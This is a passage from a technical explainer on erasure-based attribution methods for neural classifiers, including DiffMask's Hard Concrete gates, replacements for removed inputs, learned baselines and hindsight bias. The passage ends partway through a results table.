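All the randomness is in u, so once u is drawn, z is a deterministic function of γ. Gradients can then flow by the chain rule from the divergence back through the classifier and the masked embedding to z, and from there to γ and the probe's weights. Each gate gets its own gradient, which measures how the output would change with slightly more or less of that word. REINFORCE gives every gate the same loss, so it needs many samples to separate their individual contributions.

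The relaxation has two drawbacks. It needs the classifier's gradient, and a gate at exactly zero passes no gradient back, as the first row shows. Louizos and colleagues expected the second drawback to do little harm, because ReLU networks train well despite having the same property. Also, a gate that is zero on one draw may be open on the next, and the average of z over all draws changes smoothly with γ.

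A simpler option, the Binary Concrete without stretching and clipping, never removes a word completely. Another, the straight-through estimator, sets each gate to 0 or 1 when running the model but ignores that step when computing the gradient, which biases the gradient.

### The probability that a gate is open

The stretch also gives an exact formula for the expected number of non-zero gates. A gate is non-zero when s̄ is positive, which means that s is above −l/(r − l). The inverse of the sigmoid is log(s/(1 − s)), and at this threshold it equals log(−l/r). The gate is therefore open when

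(log u − log(1 − u) + γ)/τ > log(−l/r),

or, after rearranging,

log u − log(1 − u) > τ log(−l/r) − γ.

The left-hand side exceeds any number a with probability σ(−a), so

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(γ − τ log(−l/r)).

With DiffMask's settings, −τ log(−l/r) is −0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.32, and the formula becomes σ(γ + 0.32).

| γ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 or more | Probability of a non-zero gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
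| 5 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| −3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Summing the last column over all words gives the expected L₀, which has a useful gradient at every γ and needs no sampling. After training, the same probability is used as the word's attribution. De Cao and colleagues chose it over the average mask value because even a small non-zero value may leak information about the word. An attribution of 0.58 means that the gate would be open in 58% of draws, not that 58% of the word gets through.

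The temperature controls how often a gate takes an intermediate value. Louizos and colleagues used τ = 2/3 and stretched the interval to (−0.1, 1.1), so that gates could be exactly one as well as exactly zero. At γ = 0, 58% of gates fall between 0 and 0.9 with those settings, compared with 20% for DiffMask. A lower temperature makes the gates more like real deletions, but fewer draws then have a sizeable gradient. A mask only has to distinguish zero from non-zero, so DiffMask uses r = 1, which rules out gates of exactly one.

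### The direction of the stretch

The third step needs checking when implementing DiffMask from its paper, because the appendix prints the stretch as s(l − r) + r, which runs in the opposite direction. With l = −0.2 and r = 1, this is 1 − 1.2s, so a high s would close the gate. At γ = 5, the probability of keeping a word would be 0.009 instead of 0.995.

The formula must be a misprint, because according to the same appendix, a positive γ moves the distribution towards one and starting γ at 5 gives a high probability of keeping. Louizos and colleagues give the correct stretch, s(ζ − γ) + γ, where γ is the lower end of the interval and ζ the upper. Their γ is DiffMask's l, while DiffMask's γ corresponds to their log α. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formula as Louizos and colleagues.

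### Starting with the gates open

The probe computes γ as 10 times the tanh of a small network's output, plus a trainable bias. De Cao and colleagues started the bias at 5 so that an untrained probe keeps nearly everything, and they call this fundamental for good convergence.

DiffMask can combine several gates for one word, one for the embeddings and one for each layer, and it keeps the word only if all of them are open. A 12-layer model has 13 such gates. If the draws are independent, the probability of keeping a word is 0.995¹³ ≈ 0.94 when every γ is 5, and 0.58¹³, or less than one in a thousand, when every γ is 0.

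Learning a mask is hard when the text starts almost empty. Restoring a single word rarely brings back the original output, so the gradient carries little information about which words matter. Closed gates also get no gradient from the classifier's output, while the penalty on the expected count pushes every gate further down at each step, so a gate could stay closed only because it started closed.

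Starting with the gates open has a milder drawback. The derivative of the opening probability p with respect to γ is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.005 at γ = 5, compared with 0.24 at γ = 0, so plain gradient descent would be slow to start removing anything. DiffMask uses a variant of RMSprop, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and should offset much of the slowdown.

### A test against exact search

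A relaxation could train smoothly and still find poor masks. To test this, De Cao and colleagues compared its masks with the exact solutions for their small recurrent sentiment classifier (a single-layer GRU) on sentences of up to 25 words. They optimised the gates separately for each sentence instead of training a probe on many texts (amortisation), so any failure would come from the gates. They compared the relaxation with REINFORCE, which used a moving average of the loss as its correction.

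| Measure (%) | REINFORCE | Hard Concrete gates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the exact solution | 74.69 | 81.26 |
| Recall | 80.82 | 85.89 |
| F1 | 73.57 | 80.75 |
| Sentences with an optimal mask | 8.83 | 32.67 |
| Words kept | 33.13 | 30.58 |

(The running text of the paper puts the F1 of REINFORCE at 75% rather than 73.57%. The last row has no unit in the original, but it must be a percentage, since no sentence had more than 25 words.)

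The Hard Concrete gates found an optimal mask almost four times as often, while keeping slightly fewer words. They still missed the optimum in two-thirds of the sentences, even though the texts were short and each had its own optimisation. The F1 score suggests that most of these misses were close. It may also understate the quality of the masks, because a sentence can have several smallest sufficient sets. If the exact search returns "delicious" and the gates keep only the equally good "charming", their mask gets zero precision.

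The result favours the relaxation over REINFORCE with the simplest noise reduction, but does not show how the relaxation would compare with corrections that need more computation. The result also measures only how well the gates solve the erasure problem, and De Cao and colleagues argue that even the exact solution to that problem can misrepresent what a model used.

### What happens when soft masks harden

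A simpler design skips the random gates. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token, and the program multiplies the token's embedding by that number. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) did this for a classifier of DNA sequences, then tested what happened when they rounded the numbers to 0 or 1.

The classifier was a fine-tuned Nucleotide Transformer, a language model for DNA with 50 million parameters. It assigned each sequence, about 250 tokens of six DNA letters each, to one of 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. A small recurrent network learned the masks from 239,391 sequences while the classifier stayed fixed. Unlike DiffMask, it learned from the correct labels. Its objective rewarded masks that let the classifier label the masked sequence correctly but left it uncertain when each mask value m was replaced by 1 − m. Further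 terms favoured small, smooth masks.

The results are for 103,638 test sequences. Balanced accuracy is the average of each class's accuracy, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverted soft mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
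| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |
| Pieces marked relevant, classified separately | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
| Pieces marked irrelevant, classified separately | 47.13% | 31.68% | 9.58% |

With the soft masks, the classifier was almost as accurate as on the full sequence. Rounding the masks lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points for superkingdoms, 43 for phyla and 29 for genera. A reader who saw a rounded heatmap beside the soft mask's accuracy would wrongly believe that the highlighted tokens were nearly enough for the classification.

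Leakage is the obvious explanation. The mask values averaged 0.73, and 67.28% of them were above 0.5. Even if all of those had been exactly 1, the rest would have to average about 0.17 to bring the overall average to 0.73. So before rounding deleted them, those tokens were reaching the classifier at a sixth of their strength or more, on average.

Many networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. An embedding shrunk to a sixth of its strength just before this step comes out almost the same as if it had not been shrunk, but the step cannot restore an embedding that has been set to zero. How much this mattered here depends on where the Nucleotide Transformer normalises its vectors.

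However, besides changing the leak, rounding raises every value above 0.5 to 1, so a token that had entered at 0.6 now enters at full strength, and the balance among the kept tokens shifts. The masking network was also trained only with soft values, and its objective did not account for a cut at 0.5. A cut at 0.2 might have preserved far more of the accuracy.

This classifier averages the final vectors of all the tokens before it assigns a label. Berman and colleagues found that it still gave a definite prediction for a completely masked sequence, so they applied the mask again just before the averaging. Rounding then changed both the network's input and how much each position counted in the average.

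The blanks could also have confused the classifier. To address this, Berman and colleagues cut each sequence into its kept and removed stretches and classified each piece separately, without blanks. The relevant pieces did slightly worse than the rounded masks, so blanks are probably not the main cause of the drop. But cutting also separates pieces that the classifier may need to read together, so this is weak evidence for leakage specifically. A cleaner test would round only the values below 0.5 in one run and only the rest in another.

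The masks did contain real information about relevance. The rounded masks did far better than their inverted counterparts, 40.86% against 4.92% for genera. They ranked the tokens reasonably well but did not single out a sufficient set. DiffMask's gates reduce the gap between the two during training, because whenever the program draws a zero, the word is gone and the classifier has to manage without it. Fractional values still occur on other draws, so a finished mask needs its own check with every gate set to 0 or 1. (A mask of exact zeros and ones can still convey a prediction through its choice of words, which is a separate problem.)

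### Training over every budget at once

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) describes a serious alternative to Hard Concrete gates that needs neither a sparsity penalty nor random gates. The method masks the internal components of a language model, such as its attention heads (the units that move information between positions), so its results are about the training technique, not about explaining inputs.

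The method learns one score per component, each starting at zero. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in a way that changes the right answer. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components, and picks a pair of prompts.
2. It finds the constant c for which the values σ(score + c) add up to k, and uses these values as the mask.
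3. It runs the model on the first prompt. A component with mask value α contributes α times its own output plus 1 − α times its output on the second prompt.
4. It computes how strongly the model still favours the right answer for the first prompt, and adjusts the scores to increase this.

For example, with four components whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the masks for three budgets are as follows.

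| Budget | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Every value rises with the budget, and the order of the components never changes. The sets of top k components are therefore nested, like the Russian dolls the method is named after. The budget also makes a penalty unnecessary, so there is no λ to tune. Since the values must add up to k, one can rise at a given budget only if others fall, and the gradient raises a component's score only if restoring it helps more than a weighted average of the rest. A single training run covers every level of sparsity.

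Arora and colleagues evaluated the scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses hard masks. For each of ten budgets between 0.1% and 100%, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest with their values from the other prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer returns. The benchmark score is the area under the resulting curve. On the official leaderboard, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 when ranking the connections between components, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

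A set of connections that restored the model's preference exactly, at every budget, would score about 1, so these numbers are not percentages of the original behaviour. A score of 5.6 means that the reduced network favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full one. Such a large change in the output would violate DiffMask's fidelity constraint. Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure has no upper limit and hardly rewards small sets, and they add a second measure that gives small sets more weight. It is based on how often the reduced network still prefers the right answer. On this second measure, the advantage for whole components nearly disappears. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.48 on the validation data, and a well-tuned version of integrated gradients, an older method that needs no training, averaged 0.47.

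Matryoshka Attribution's saving in compute is clearer. It took 500 training steps, with one backward pass each, to rank whole components, and 5,000 steps to rank connections. A version of the Hard Concrete approach took 3,000 steps for a single level of sparsity. Training that version at many levels, to get a comparable range of masks, took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution, and it scored lower on average.

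Matryoshka Attribution trains with soft masks, like the DNA method, but its rankings still worked with hard ones. When Arora and colleagues also trained with hard masks, the average benchmark score on validation data fell from 2.06 to 1.96 for components and rose from 6.59 to 6.88 for connections. One likely reason the rankings worked with hard masks is that the random budgets make the scores useful at every cut-off, whereas the DNA masks had to work only at the values they took. Matryoshka Attribution also replaces a removed component's output with its output on a second prompt, which is a more normal input for the next layer than the vector of zeros used in the DNA method.

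The technique cannot be applied to words as it stands, because the scores belong to components that are the same for every prompt, while the word at a given position differs from one review to the next. Applying it to words would require learning new scores for each text or training a network to predict them, which Arora and colleagues suggest as future work for model components. The nested order could also cause problems. If the best single word in a review is "decent" and the best pair is "not bad", no ranking of the words can produce both sets. Such conflicts seem to be rare among model components. When Arora and colleagues trained separate Hard Concrete masks at different sparsities, on average 90% of the components in a smaller set also appeared in the larger one.

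## What takes the place of a removed input

Removing a word from a classifier's input means either closing the gap or putting something else there, and the output then depends on the replacement as well as on the loss of the word. When an erasure method finds a set of words sufficient for a prediction, it therefore shows only that those words are enough when a particular vector, symbol or other substitute replaces the rest. The smallest sufficient set may be different with another replacement.

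### Six ways to remove "not"

The table shows six ways of removing "not" from "The soup was not bad".

| Replacement | What the model receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The soup was bad" | Later words move up, and the shorter text can mean something new |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the embedding of "not" | Zeros need not mean "no word" to the model |
| Mask token | A special symbol in place of "not" | Many models never saw the symbol in training |
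| Hiding from attention | The full text, but no other position can read "not" | Ordinary texts have no such gaps |
| Averaging over substitutes | "very bad", "so bad", "not bad" and others in turn | It is slow, and the substitutes can restore what was missing |
| Learned baseline vector | A vector that training has adjusted | The vector can push the output towards one label |

The mask token comes from models such as BERT, which were trained to predict hidden words. The token marked the position of hidden words, so it at least appeared in BERT's training inputs.

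Hiding a word from attention works in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's large language models. Each position in a transformer gathers information from the others with weights that add up to 1. Hase and colleagues set the weight on a removed word to zero and rescale the rest. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Unlike deletion, this keeps the remaining words in their original positions.

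Averaging over substitutes uses a second language model to propose words w for the gap, and weights the classifier's output by how likely each word is:

Σ_w p(w | kept words) f(y | text with w).

Suppose the second model proposes "very" with probability 0.5, "not" with 0.3 and "so" with 0.2, and the classifier gives the three resulting texts probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.05 for "positive". The average is 0.275, which still partly reflects the removed word because the second model can guess it. When the context makes a word easy to guess, the average stays close to the original prediction, even if the classifier relied on that word.

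A learned mask limits what can replace an input, because its gates take fractional values during training and a word can't be partly deleted. The replacement must be able to blend with the original, as vectors and attention weights can. De Cao and colleagues learn the replacement vector rather than use zero, the obvious choice, because they argue that using zero makes a strong assumption about the embedding space, namely that its origin carries no information.

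### Which replacement disturbs a classifier least

Hase and colleagues compared the first five replacements on two tasks, SNLI and a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each task, they fine-tuned ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, a related model, from different random seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Accuracy falls partly because information is missing, but the amount removed was the same for every replacement, so they attribute the differences between replacements to how much each one made the input differ from the model's training data.

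The two best ways to remove an input were replacing it with a mask token and hiding it from attention. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on sentiment, and deletion did up to 4.72 points worse than hiding for RoBERTa.

Averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it is the only replacement that produces natural text. The set-up may explain part of the gap. For the other four replacements, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per text and took the majority prediction, which tends to cancel errors. They used only one mask for averaging because it was so slow.

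### What the output on masked text depends on

Even the best of these replacements produces text unlike the training data. A common complaint is that we then cannot tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues do not find this convincing. For one trained model, the replacement caused the change, and a model that found the masked text familiar would be a different model. They offer another argument:

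1. People expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned, from its training data, to treat words as evidence.
2. Masked texts contain things that the training data did not.
3. On such texts, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and design choices such as the learning rate, because the model had no data to learn from.
4. Erasure computes its explanations from these outputs.

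The explanation therefore partly reflects chance details of training, which nobody expects it to reflect. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys a different kind of information than people think it does.

Their example is a BERT classifier fine-tuned on a sentiment dictionary, so every input is a single word. To explain its prediction for "good", one replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. But the dictionary has no entry for the mask token, so the fine-tuning data didn't determine the second output. If two training runs with different seeds both give "good" a probability of 0.95, but give the mask token 0.90 and 0.30, the importance of "good" is 0.05 in one classifier and 0.65 in the other, even though the two might agree on every word in the dictionary.

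The third premise is most plausible for sufficiency tests, which replace at least half of the text and sometimes 95% of it. Learned masks face the same problem, since they are optimized to remove as much of the input as possible. The premise is less plausible when one mask token appears in a sentence of thirty words, because this is a small departure from normal text and BERT was pretrained on many such sentences.

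### Training the classifier on masked text

The remedy that Hase and colleagues propose is to make masked text familiar. During fine-tuning, they add to each batch a second copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and its label unchanged. Keeping the label may look wrong when the words that justify it are gone. Their answer is that a good model will learn to give probabilities that suit whatever evidence remains. (Feng and colleagues did something different with their reduced questions: they trained the model to be unsure about them.)

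Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement then made almost no difference. Accuracy on unmasked text fell by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest drop was 1.46 points, on a task about the findings of medical trials, while accuracy on a fact-checking dataset rose by 0.06 points.

The explanations changed much more. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random sets of words to find the one that best preserved the model's confidence. The best sets made the standard classifier 1.5 points more confident than the full text did, but made the retrained classifier 15.4 points less confident. Apparently many small sets looked sufficient only because the standard model behaved oddly on fragments, much like the SQuAD model whose question was reduced to the word "did".

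One objection to retraining the classifier on masked inputs is that the explanations then describe a different model. Retraining changes the weights and may change which words the classifier relies on. For example, if the original classifier marks down every review that names a certain restaurant chain, masked copies of those reviews would often lack the name, so retraining would push the classifier to use other evidence as well. An explanation of the retrained classifier could then miss the fault in the original.

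Whether the objection succeeds depends on who needs the explanation. A developer who has not yet released a classifier can retrain it, then release and explain the retrained version, so the explanation describes the model in use. Accuracy may drop by about a point. Hase and colleagues add that it would be a mistake to keep the standard model merely because it seems easier to explain. Retraining is of little help to an auditor who has to examine a classifier already in use. The auditor can only try several replacements for the removed words and trust the words that come up under most of them.

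The remedy is also incomplete. Hase and colleagues trained on random masks, but an explanation method picks unusual ones, and the researchers don't claim to have entirely removed the influence of the random seed. They also tried training on real explanations, but this took a lot of computation, and the explanations kept changing as the model did. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of standard models.

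### When the replacement favours a label

DiffMask keeps the classifier fixed and learns the replacement, a baseline vector b that is the same at every position and in every text. It computes a masked embedding as x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b. To mask hidden states instead of words, it uses the same formula with a separate baseline for each layer.

A learned baseline works badly if b itself points to an answer. Suppose a text made only of baseline vectors gets a probability of 0.9 for "positive". A review that the classifier scores at 0.9 then needs no words at all, because the empty mask reproduces its output exactly. A review scored at 0.1 does need words, since its divergence from the empty mask is

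0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76 nats.

With a margin of 0.5, the smallest sufficient set is empty for every review that scores above about 0.505. This covers practically all positive predictions, so they get no highlighted words, while negative ones do. Testing which words are needed does not help either, because the output is still 0.9 when b replaces "delicious" and "charming", so neither word seems to matter.

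The empty mask is correct as a comparison with the baseline b, but a reader who sees nothing highlighted will probably conclude that the classifier ignored the review. Printing the output for the all-baseline text beside the mask would show the reader that the classifier outputs "positive" by default and that the review did not change this.

Training can favour such a baseline. Suppose 60 reviews score 0.9 and 40 score 0.1, the margin is 0.03, and one word is enough whenever the empty mask fails. If the all-baseline text scores 0.5, every review needs a word and the masks keep 100 in total. If it scores 0.9, only the 40 low-scoring reviews need one, so the masks keep 40. Because the objective penalises each word kept, training favours the lopsided baseline, provided that a single negative word can still overcome it. De Cao and colleagues do not report what their classifiers output for an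 all-baseline text, although checking takes only one run for each text length. At least some models have strong defaults, since the DNA classifier described earlier gave a definite prediction for a completely masked sequence.

A different rule for choosing the baseline would weaken the pull but not remove it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson replace a model component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement's loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. They attribute any extra loss from zeros or random values to misleading information in the replacement. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, includes such constants, starting each at the component's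 mean output and improving it by gradient descent. For the 100 reviews, the constant output with the lowest average divergence is the mean score, 0.58. This is far closer to neutral than 0.9, but the mean would be 0.82 if 90 of the reviews were positive.

### A brain scan that turns healthy

Blacking out parts of an image can push a classifier towards a default label. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the label flips to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Predictions drifted towards "healthy" across scans even when the researchers did not black out the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

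They measure the problem, known as missingness bias, as the KL divergence between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and how often it does so on full ones. If a model splits evenly between two labels on full scans and calls 80% of masked scans healthy, the bias is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats.

Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a scan with its tumour covered looks healthy. The measure can also miss errors, since flips in opposite directions cancel out.

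Their correction leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and passes its output scores s through a small linear layer, Ws + c, which has only six adjustable numbers when there are two classes. They fit W and c so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the full input, preferably with a separate correction for each amount of masking. Across medical images, tables and questions, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining on masked inputs, although retraining did best on the brain scans.

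For a review made only of baseline vectors, the correction should replace 0.9 with roughly the share of reviews that the classifier labels positive. The correction uses only the output scores, so two masked texts with the same scores get the same correction, whatever words they contain. It therefore cannot restore distinctions lost by replacing words with baseline vectors.

### A baseline fitted to one text

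A learned baseline is riskier when it only has to work for a single text. De Cao and colleagues normally train one probe on many texts, which is called amortisation, mainly to avoid hindsight bias. When they instead optimised the mask and the baselines for one example on their sentiment model, the method masked every hidden state at every layer.

The reason is the most extreme form of the default-label problem. A baseline for this model has 768 adjustable numbers, while a probability distribution over five labels has only four that can vary freely. Optimising the baseline may therefore produce a vector that gives the right output by itself. In that case, the mask keeps nothing and the fidelity constraint still holds, but the explanation contains no information about the text.

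Sharing the baselines among all 8,544 training sentences blocks this shortcut. Masking every hidden state in a layer then gives all sentences of the same length the same output. That output cannot match both a very negative prediction and a very positive one, but it can still match the most common prediction, so shared baselines can still produce that label by default.

De Cao and colleagues then removed the learned baseline as well, and the method failed to find any meaningful pattern. They conclude that DiffMask needs both amortisation and the learned baseline. Their evidence is a set of plots for one example, which leaves out one of the four combinations, a shared probe with a fixed replacement such as zeros or the mask token. Without that combination, we can't tell how much a shared learned baseline improves on a fixed one, though we know that fitting a baseline to one text is harmful.

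### Replacements in large language models

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token, so their training gives them no symbol for a missing word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. One was fine-tuned on the task and the other was trained only to follow instructions. They counted a changed film-review sentence as abnormal if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which words to replace.

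| Replacement | Abnormal, fine-tuned model | Abnormal, instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Hiding from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| New words from an editing model | 0.4–0.9% | 1.3–2.6% |

The fine-tuned model hardly reacted to any replacement, while nearly every text with mask or unknown-word tokens registered as abnormal for the instruction-following model. The editing model, a version of Pythia-2.8B, avoided this problem by writing fluent text. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instructed it to change the prediction, so the words it inserts are evidence for another label. Its edits can therefore help test which words would flip the answer, but not which words are enough to preserve it.

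Researchers still use such tokens with models of this kind. *SPEX* (2025) replaced words in a moral dilemma given to GPT-4o mini with unknown-word tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask symbol, on the grounds that this removes their meaning without making the input unusual. The Gemma results give reason to doubt that, but they come from one small model. A larger model may well treat the symbol as a blank to ignore, as a person would.

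One alternative is to have a second model replace the removed words with neutral ones. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini for this, because leaving words out often breaks the grammar and makes the generated text erratic. The explanation then depends on the second model's choice of neutral words. For example, replacing "delicious" with "edible" makes a review faintly negative.

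*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens from attention instead, which avoids retokenizing the text and keeps every position unchanged. In the Gemma test, hiding tokens did better than using either special token, but most of the texts still counted as abnormal.

A poor replacement for a removed input can obscure the effect of removing it. *OmniTrace* (2026) traces the answers of models that take text, images, sound and video back to their sources. Replacing every token of a randomly chosen text passage with the same average embedding lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 nats per token, regardless of the passage. Blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03. Replacing the source that the method ranked highest with blanks lowered it by 0.31 in one of the models. With average embeddings, an irrelevant passage would have looked several times as important as the top-ranked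 source does with blanks. For sound and video, the two kinds of replacement gave similar results.

Diffusion language models answer much of the objection that masked text is unfamiliar, because they learn to fill in masked tokens at every position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding of such a model as the baseline for its attributions and describes it as a learned state of "no information at this position". The replacement still isn't neutral, because the model assigns higher probability to some completions than to others, and so may favour a label even when every word is masked.

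## Hindsight bias and predicting the mask from hidden states

Even with a perfectly neutral replacement, the smallest sufficient set can leave out inputs the model used, and calling those inputs unused is hindsight bias. To avoid this mistake, DiffMask predicts the mask from the model's hidden states, using a probe whose parameters are shared across all texts.

### Are there more 8s than 1s?

De Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial task. A model receives a sequence of digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and must determine whether the first query digit occurs more often in the sequence than the second. For the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, 1, the answer is yes, because 8 occurs three times and 1 occurs twice.

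1. The model answers almost every new sequence correctly, and there are more than ten billion possible sequences, so it cannot have memorised them.
2. No procedure can do this without taking both digits into account, so the model must count the 8s and the 1s.
3. When the model receives a single 8 and nothing else, it also answers yes.
4. Erasure therefore keeps one 8 and marks the other five digits as irrelevant.
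5. So the smallest sufficient set can leave out inputs that the model used.

A better search algorithm would not help, because a single 8 is the correct solution to the erasure problem. But the highlighted 8 is still a poor guide to the model. Changing the 3 to a 1 would make the count three to three and the answer no, and nobody could predict that from the 8 alone.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe hindsight bias as a form of overfitting. When the search for a mask starts over on each example, the model's prediction is already known and the mask only has to reproduce it. That takes less of the input than the model needed to reach the prediction.

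### One small classifier for each layer

Each of a word's gates, one for the embeddings and one for each layer of the model, comes from its own small classifier. The gate at layer d acts as a vote vᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾ on word i, and the mask at depth d is the product of the votes up to that layer:

zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × vᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × vᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾.

A single vote to remove a word is therefore final. Here are some invented votes for a model with two layers.

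| Word | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Mask at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | remove | keep | keep | removed |
| "waiter" | keep | remove | keep | removed |
| "charming" | keep | keep | keep | kept |

Since words never come back, one can record the layer at which each word drops out. For example, "waiter" drops out at layer 1. Even when the deciding vote came from a late layer, the program always applies the mask to the embeddings and runs the model again from the start, so a removed word is missing from the entire second run.

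Each classifier computes its vote on a word from two vectors, the word's embedding xᵢ and its hidden state hᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾. The paper's main text describes the input as all the hidden states up to that layer, but the formula in the appendix uses only these two vectors. The classifier has a single output and one hidden layer, whose width is a quarter of the dimension of the model's hidden states. For a 12-layer BERT with 768-dimensional states, this means 192 units and about 295,000 parameters per classifier, or 3.8 million parameters for all 13.

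The probe reads only one position, so it has access to the rest of the text only through what the model has already mixed into that position's hidden state. At the embeddings, the vector for "charming" contains nothing about "delicious". The probe therefore has to treat "charming" in this review much as it would in a review with no other positive word. Removing "charming" from that other review would change the output, so the probe learns to keep it in both.

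The version of DiffMask that masks hidden states instead of words runs the model onward from the masked layer. Its classifiers take only the hidden state as input, and each layer has its own mask, with no product of votes. De Cao and colleagues chose this design to test whether a hidden state's usefulness can be predicted from that state alone.

### Sharing parameters and withholding later layers

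In this design, all texts share the same probe parameters, and the probe at a given layer has no access to later layers. The term amortisation usually refers only to the sharing of parameters, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues use it for both restrictions.

The digit task shows why sharing matters. If the probe reads a hidden state that identifies a digit as one of the two in the query but contains no counts, the rule it learns for 8s has to work in every sequence. If it removes each 8 with probability 0.5 and keeps all the 1s, a sequence with eight 8s and one 1 still gives the right answer about 96% of the time. With four 8s and three 1s, however, the answer is right only if all four 8s are kept, which happens once in 16 draws. Sequences with such close counts push the probe towards keeping every 8, and the same reasoning applies to the 1s.

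A probe trained on a single sequence faces no such pressure. If the answer is yes, it can remove all the 1s.

Sharing one probe across all examples does not prevent hindsight bias if the probe can see later layers. If it could read the model's final state, which contains the answer, it could learn the rule "when the answer is yes, remove all the 1s". This rule works for every sequence, so training on many sequences would not discourage it. The Readout Bottleneck, an attribution method published by Schulz and colleagues in 2020, trains one mask predictor for all examples but lets it read later layers. De Cao and colleagues argue that this makes the method prone to hindsight bias. The argument is convincing, but neither they nor Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested a shared predictor with access to later layers on a task with a known answer.

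Withholding later layers is not enough to prevent hindsight bias either. The embeddings of the full text determine everything the model computes from them, so a large probe that read all the embeddings together could count the digits itself and keep a single 8. DiffMask's probe cannot do this because it processes each word separately. De Cao and colleagues say that other probe architectures would also fit their framework, and that the ones they tried made little difference to the results. But a probe that can work out the answer from the whole text could bring hindsight bias back.

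### The test on digits

To test DiffMask on the digit task, De Cao and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of up to ten digits and set aside a tenth for validation. Each digit had a 50% chance of being one of the two query digits; otherwise, it was one of the other eight. The network joins each digit's embedding to the embeddings of the two query digits and passes them through a feed-forward layer, which outputs two numbers per digit. A GRU then reads these pairs of numbers, and its last state gives the answer. The network answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

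De Cao and colleagues inferred the true attribution from how this model works. The feed-forward layer processes one digit at a time, so it cannot count. When they plotted its outputs, the points for the first query digit, the second query digit and all other digits formed clusters that straight lines could separate. They concluded that the feed-forward layer picks out the query digits and the GRU counts them. A faithful attribution should therefore divide the credit equally among the hidden states of the query digits and give none to the rest.

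They measured each method's distance from this target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 nats for distributions with no overlap. If three digits deserve equal credit and a method gives all of it to one of them, the divergence is 0.32. The comparison included exact erasure, the method of Schulz and colleagues, and a 2019 method by Guan and colleagues. The last two add noise to the inputs and observe the effect on the output. The comparison also included integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients of the output as the input changes gradually from a baseline to its real value.

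| Method | Average divergence from the true attribution (nats) |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
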